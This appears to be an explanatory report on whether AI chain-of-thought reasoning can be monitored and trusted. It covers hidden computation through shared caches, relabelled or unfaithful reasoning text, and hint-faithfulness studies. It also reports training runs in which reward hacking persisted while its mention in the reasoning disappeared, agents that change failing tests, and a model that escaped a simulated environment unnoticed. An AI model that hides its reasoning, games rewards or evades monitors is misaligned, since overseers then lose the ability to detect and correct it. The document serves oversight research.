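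A model stores the keys and values from earlier positions in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Looped models usually keep a separate cache for each pass. The sixth pass at one position then reads only what the sixth pass stored at earlier positions, so information can't move back to an earlier pass. Separate caches take up a lot of memory, and the Huginn paper describes a way for passes to share them.

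Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but has room for only five caches.

1. At the first token, the sixth pass overwrites what the first pass stored.
2. At the second token, the first pass reads this newer result and builds on it.
3. By its sixth pass, the second token has taken the result five passes further, and it stores the new result in the same place.
4. The third token continues from there.

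So the hidden chain grows by about five passes with every token. After 1,000 tokens it is about 5,000 passes long, although no token went through more than ten. The model would still have to produce tokens, but they could be filler. The argument for CoT monitoring assumes that only written tokens carry results from later layers back to earlier ones, which is not true of such a model.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra shares caches in this way. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the cache between their small model's two passes, which halved the cache's size but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

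### An experiment on mental arithmetic

Baert tested whether models could do long calculations on a few variables, with steps such as "b = b − d" and "d = a + 1", and give the final value of one variable without writing any reasoning. The calculation length at which GPT-6 Astra succeeded half the time was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4.

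Baert then noticed that Astra could sometimes use statistical tricks to predict the result of a long, simple calculation without doing all the steps. Two new versions of the test made such tricks harder. One used only swaps, and the other used addition, subtraction and a bit-by-bit comparison of two numbers (XOR). All models scored lower, but Astra still did roughly three times as well as the others.

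These results show that Astra is unusually good at calculating without written steps, but not that it shares caches or has any other hidden recurrence. Baert acknowledges that the original result proves nothing by itself. A model that merges steps in pairs could handle three times as many steps with fewer than two extra rounds. Swaps may be even easier. For instance, swaps of four variables are permutations of four objects, and TC0 circuits can compose any number of them.

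The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't contradict Pachocki's statement either. Doubling the number of layers would lengthen tasks about sixfold by the forum post's estimate, which is close to Baert's factor of seven. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the estimate measures task length by the time people need, while Baert counts steps.

The experiment included only OpenAI models, so it doesn't show whether Astra also stands out from other companies' best models. Baert tried to test Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but Anthropic's systems blocked the requests.

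### What disclosure would settle the matter

Astra's decreased monitorability has several possible causes. Loops may let the model do more computation before each token. Better training may have the same effect without a change in architecture, which fits OpenAI's finding that models reason better without CoT when their base models predict text more accurately.

Raschka favours a third explanation, that more capable models make fewer mistakes and therefore write shorter chains. Astra needs fewer tokens than its predecessor to reach the same accuracy. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* earlier found that models that think for longer tend to be more monitorable. These explanations are compatible, and the published evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

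According to Kahn, Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more details of Astra's architecture. Some of them would answer the open questions about depth directly:

- **The scope of the depth figure.** OpenAI could state the opaque serial depth of a whole answer, calculated by a published method, and not only compare an undefined "depth" with GPT-4's.
- **The cache.** If every pass reads only what the same pass stored earlier, and vectors have no other way back, Baert's objection doesn't apply to Astra. If passes share a cache, the number of loops per token doesn't limit the depth of a long answer.
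- **The number of loops.** The figure for the released model may reflect a setting that OpenAI could raise. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the forum post quotes, asked whether a small amount of further training would let the model make good use of many more loops.

Greenblatt also asked whether the architecture makes it natural to increase depth greatly in future models. Published work gives some reason to doubt that it does. In the forum post's literature survey, which Claude Fable compiled at the author's request, the number of loops has fallen as models have grown. Huginn averaged 32 during training, Ouro used four, and the largest looped model in the survey, with 20 billion weights, used two. However, none of these models is close to the size of a frontier model.

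These disclosures would establish how much sequential computation Astra can do without writing it down, but explaining why its monitorability fell would take a controlled comparison. OpenAI could train two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare how well monitors can read them at the same level of ability. If the model allows it, OpenAI could also run Astra with different numbers of loops and measure what it can do without written reasoning. If its scores hardly changed, the loops would be an unlikely explanation for its skill at mental arithmetic.

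## Judge a claim that written reasoning is faithful

Outsiders who knew exactly how much a model such as GPT-6 Astra can compute without writing would still have to decide how far to trust what it writes. Many researchers already trust this text. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that build chain of thought (CoT) into a model or dataset, 244 also treat it as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did so.

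Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer. People often infer faithfulness from other properties, which a text can have without being faithful. For example, a model could compare two suppliers in writing and recommend the first for reasons the comparison leaves out.

| Property | Meaning | How the text could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Without the text, the model would do worse | The model would have recommended the same supplier immediately |
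| Readable | The model uses words as a reader understands them | The model writes "blue" for the cheaper offer |
| Complete | The text includes everything that influenced the answer | The text omits that the user had praised the first supplier, which tipped the balance |
| True | The steps in the text contributed to the answer as described | The text compares delivery times, but these had no effect on the choice |

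A faithful text is complete and true. No text is strictly complete, because a forward pass performs billions of operations and adds only one token. For oversight, a text is complete enough if it mentions every influence an overseer would want to know about.

Expressivity theorems can show only whether a model needs written reasoning to solve a task. A theorem can show that the model must write about n tokens, but its proof doesn't require those tokens to be readable, complete or true.

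### The same computation in other words

If a transformer can solve a problem by writing intermediate steps, another transformer can solve it in the same number of steps by writing text that people can't read. To see why, suppose a model keeps a running tally for parity, writing "even" or "odd" after each input bit, and finally answers yes if the number of ones is odd.

The model has two vectors for every word. It uses one when it reads the word, and it compares the other with the output of the last layer to decide what to write next. If we swap both vectors of "odd" with those of "lamp", and both vectors of "even" with those of "river", every layer still receives and produces the same numbers, but the model writes "lamp" where it used to write "odd" and "river" where it used to write "even". If we instead swap the vectors of "odd" with those of "even", the text looks like an ordinary tally,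 but every entry is false.

| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | odd | odd | even | odd | yes |
| "Lamp" and "river" | lamp | lamp | river | lamp | yes |
| "Odd" and "even" exchanged | even | even | odd | even | yes |

All three models repeat the previous word after a 0 and switch words after a 1. They differ only in which word they start with and how they interpret the final word.

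The argument works for any task and any one-to-one relabelling of the words a model reasons in. If some of these words also occur in the question, the model can reason in new words that have copies of the old words' vectors. Every proof that a transformer can solve a task with a certain number of written steps therefore also implies that a transformer can solve it in as many steps while writing gibberish. Proofs that a task requires many steps don't rule out gibberish either, because relabelling doesn't change the text's length.

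*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on), each of which a program can calculate from the earlier ones. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still find the right answer. Another could calculate two numbers at a time and write down only one, so half of the intermediate results would never appear.

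Levy and colleagues compare a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person would write whatever helps with the next ten seconds, perhaps in a private shorthand. They argue that reasoning tokens likewise store the state of a computation rather than explain it.

Levy and colleagues also state that the text is not a faithful explanation. Their examples show only that it doesn't have to be one, and they rely on other people's experiments for the stronger claim. Text can both store a state and explain it, as the original parity tally does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this point about language models, which often imitate how people write out their reasoning.

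### Where readability comes from

Since complexity theory can't guarantee readable text, readability has to come from training, above all from the human writing that models first learn to predict. Later training that rewards only correct answers gives the same reward whether a tally uses "lamp" or "odd", so it doesn't favor English. English may still not disappear quickly, because a model that began to write "lamp" for "odd" without also learning to read it that way would give more wrong answers. But the model would lose no reward if its writing and reading changed together gradually.

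A paraphrase test can detect such drift. Researchers replace the written reasoning with a version that means the same to people, then let the model continue. If "lamp" becomes "light", the relabelled model can no longer recover its tally. A model that uses words in their ordinary sense should do about as well as before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that unfamiliar wording can also lower performance for harmless reasons, so an earlier study first trained its models briefly on the paraphrased text.

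Passing this test doesn't guarantee faithful written reasoning in future models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that transformers can hide a computation in ordinary-looking text so well that no practical test would detect it. They expect that training a model to do this would eventually succeed, given enough training.

### A motive takes little computation

Suppose an AI purchasing agent has to total each of 40 bids from long price lists and can't do this without writing down the sums. The two lowest totals are almost equal, and the agent chooses the company that its user praised earlier. Choosing based on that praise takes one lookup, which easily fits into the forward pass that produces the company's name. The written sums are necessary, readable and correct, but the agent never writes down why it preferred that company.

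A model can write out a long computation correctly and then combine the result with anything it can work out in a single pass. A reader can notice this only if the written steps allow just one answer. If a model is asked whether a count is odd, and its tally ends in "odd" but it answers no, the reader can see the contradiction. But if the model is choosing between two bids and its sums show them to be nearly equal, it can pick either one without contradicting the sums.

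The argument that hard reasoning must be written out therefore doesn't apply to motives that require no planning, such as a preference for one company or a desire to please the user.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

Researchers test whether written reasoning is complete by asking a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, then checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* gives the example "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)." If the model switches to A when the hint is added, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

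In experiments of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025, reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20 percent of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026). Results vary widely between models. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports a score on the professor hint of 81.7 percent for QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, and 43.9 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, which isn't a reasoning model. In 67 to 76 percent of cases in that study, the models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint, often without mentioning it. The study counts failing to mention the hint as hidden unfaithfulness, but a hint that didn't change the answer may have had no influence to report.

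*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these tests wrongly count incomplete texts as unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed because they omitted the hint passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving models more room to reason raised the share of texts that mentioned the hint to as much as 90 percent in some settings. So a missing hint doesn't show that the rest of the text is made up. But a text can still omit what an overseer most needs to know, such as that an agent followed an instruction an attacker planted in a web page.

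Low rates in these tests don't contradict the argument that hard reasoning must be written out, because copying a letter from a hint isn't hard reasoning. The tests are also becoming harder to run, though *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* argues that they remain mostly usable. It quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 used hints far less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly ever, which leaves few cases to examine.

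### Unfaithful text can still be informative

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether monitoring written reasoning is pointless, as some people conclude from the hint experiments. It gave models questions they couldn't answer without a clue, and some of the clues were usable only with written reasoning. When a model used one of these, its text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that it had, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report*.

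The professor's hint gives the answer in one letter. If a clue instead hides the answer in a long calculation, the model has to write out parts of that calculation, and a monitor can recognize them even if the model writes that it solved the problem without help. That statement would be false, but the text would still reveal that the model used the clue. Monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its text, can therefore be high when faithfulness is low.

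A model might also settle on its answer first and then write a justification. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal vectors of two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on the test tasks. They tested whether a probe, a small trained network, could predict the final answer from the model's vector at each point in the written reasoning.

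For parity, both models evidently computed the answer as they wrote. They had the whole string from the start, so they could in principle have worked out the answer before writing. But until they had counted the last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 50 percent, which is chance. Right after the last digit, that probability rose to 94 percent for Qwen3-32B and 97 percent for the smaller model.

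On easier questions, such as those about common sense, the probe found a rough signal of the answer within the first few words. The researchers then let Qwen3-32B skip its written reasoning whenever this signal was strong. It skipped the reasoning on 16.2 percent of the common-sense questions and none of the parity questions, and its average accuracy over all 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 points. Written reasoning is probably not needed on questions where the signal is strong. However, the probes searched only for answers, not for motives. A probe can also miss information in a form it wasn't trained to detect.

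### What happens when someone changes a step

Jia and Mu tested how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model follows the altered step, it should get a wrong answer. In a parity tally, for example, changing any one entry would reverse the final answer.

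| Test questions | Accuracy without tampering | Wrong answers after one altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answers depended on the text. The three rows aren't fully comparable, because the mathematics questions had altered numbers and the others had misleading statements. But the difference remained when Jia and Mu altered only numbers. When they did this on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5 percent of the answers became wrong.

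The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that monitoring fails on both easy and hard tasks. They argue that on easy tasks the model ignores its text, which then "carries no signal", and that on hard tasks errors spread before a monitor can step in. But a model that recovers from someone else's mistake may have reread the question, and its original text could still have described how it solved the problem. On hard tasks, a monitor can read the faulty step before the agent acts on the result.

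Recovery can even be a sign of careful reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason, followed the altered steps less often, which Jia and Mu attribute to its checking of its own work. They also say that their method tests whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation behind the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that cut, altered or paraphrased reasoning, and notes that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model.

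### Training can remove the mention and leave the behaviour

If a monitor finds bad intentions in a model's reasoning, a developer might be tempted to penalize such text during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which this kind of pressure acted on the written reasoning. The behaviour in question was reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

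| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the number of hacks grew by the same 26 percent as the associated features. Every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned would rise from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would see fewer hacks, even though the model was hacking more. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests the pressure caused the change.

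Training can also make text more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that helps predict the model's own output. The reward needs no monitor, so training with it doesn't teach the model to evade one. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

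The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps you predict another. Relabelling doesn't change mutual information, so the "lamp" tally predicts the answer exactly as well as the "odd" tally. This reward therefore can't by itself keep text readable. The text evidently stayed readable in the experiments, since monitors could make better use of it afterwards.

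Models may also learn to leave things out on request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, but its strong control went unnoticed at first because the test didn't exist when the model came out. In November, Pachocki reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting a topic when told to, but still struggle to keep omitting it over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网科技 notes, the institute gave no figure for how often models omit topics without being told to.

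### Evidence for relying on the text in one task

A company that wants to use written reasoning to catch a coding agent changing a failing test instead of fixing the program should first find out whether the agent can do this without writing out any reasoning. Changing a test may take only one line, and if the agent can do it without written reasoning, the company would be relying only on the agent's habit of writing down what it does. A paraphrase test would show whether the agent uses its words in their usual sense.

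The most direct evidence comes from runs in which the company knows why the agent changed a test. The company could place a temptation in some runs, such as a note promising a bonus if all tests pass by noon, and identify the runs in which the agent changed a test because of it. The monitor then has to pick out those runs by reading the agent's written reasoning. If it finds all of 300 such runs, the company can be 95 percent confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of such runs, because a monitor that missed 1 percent would find all 300 only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

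This figure applies to temptations like the planted ones. Korbak and colleagues recommend also testing monitors against opponents trying to evade them, so the company should repeat the test with an agent instructed to hide its reasons. False alarms matter less if the company can easily discard a suspicious attempt and have the agent try again.

Evidence from inside the model could reveal omissions that no planted case covers. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a method that translates a model's internal vectors into words, layer by layer, for each token the model writes. A classifier then uses features of this record to detect where the written reasoning stops matching the computation. The classifier learns from examples, so it also needs testing on the company's own task.

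The company should compare the monitor with the alternative of watching only the agent's actions, which can also fail. In one of the UK institute's experiments, models tried to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards refused to try in 64 percent of the runs. When it went through with an attempt, it escaped unnoticed 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Imperfect written reasoning is worth reading if it helps a monitor catch some of the attempts it would miss by checking actions alone.

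Any of these results may no longer hold after the developer trains the model further. In Google's small run, a monitor that caught only the hacks mentioned in the model's written reasoning would have missed about one in nine at the start and more than one in three by the end.
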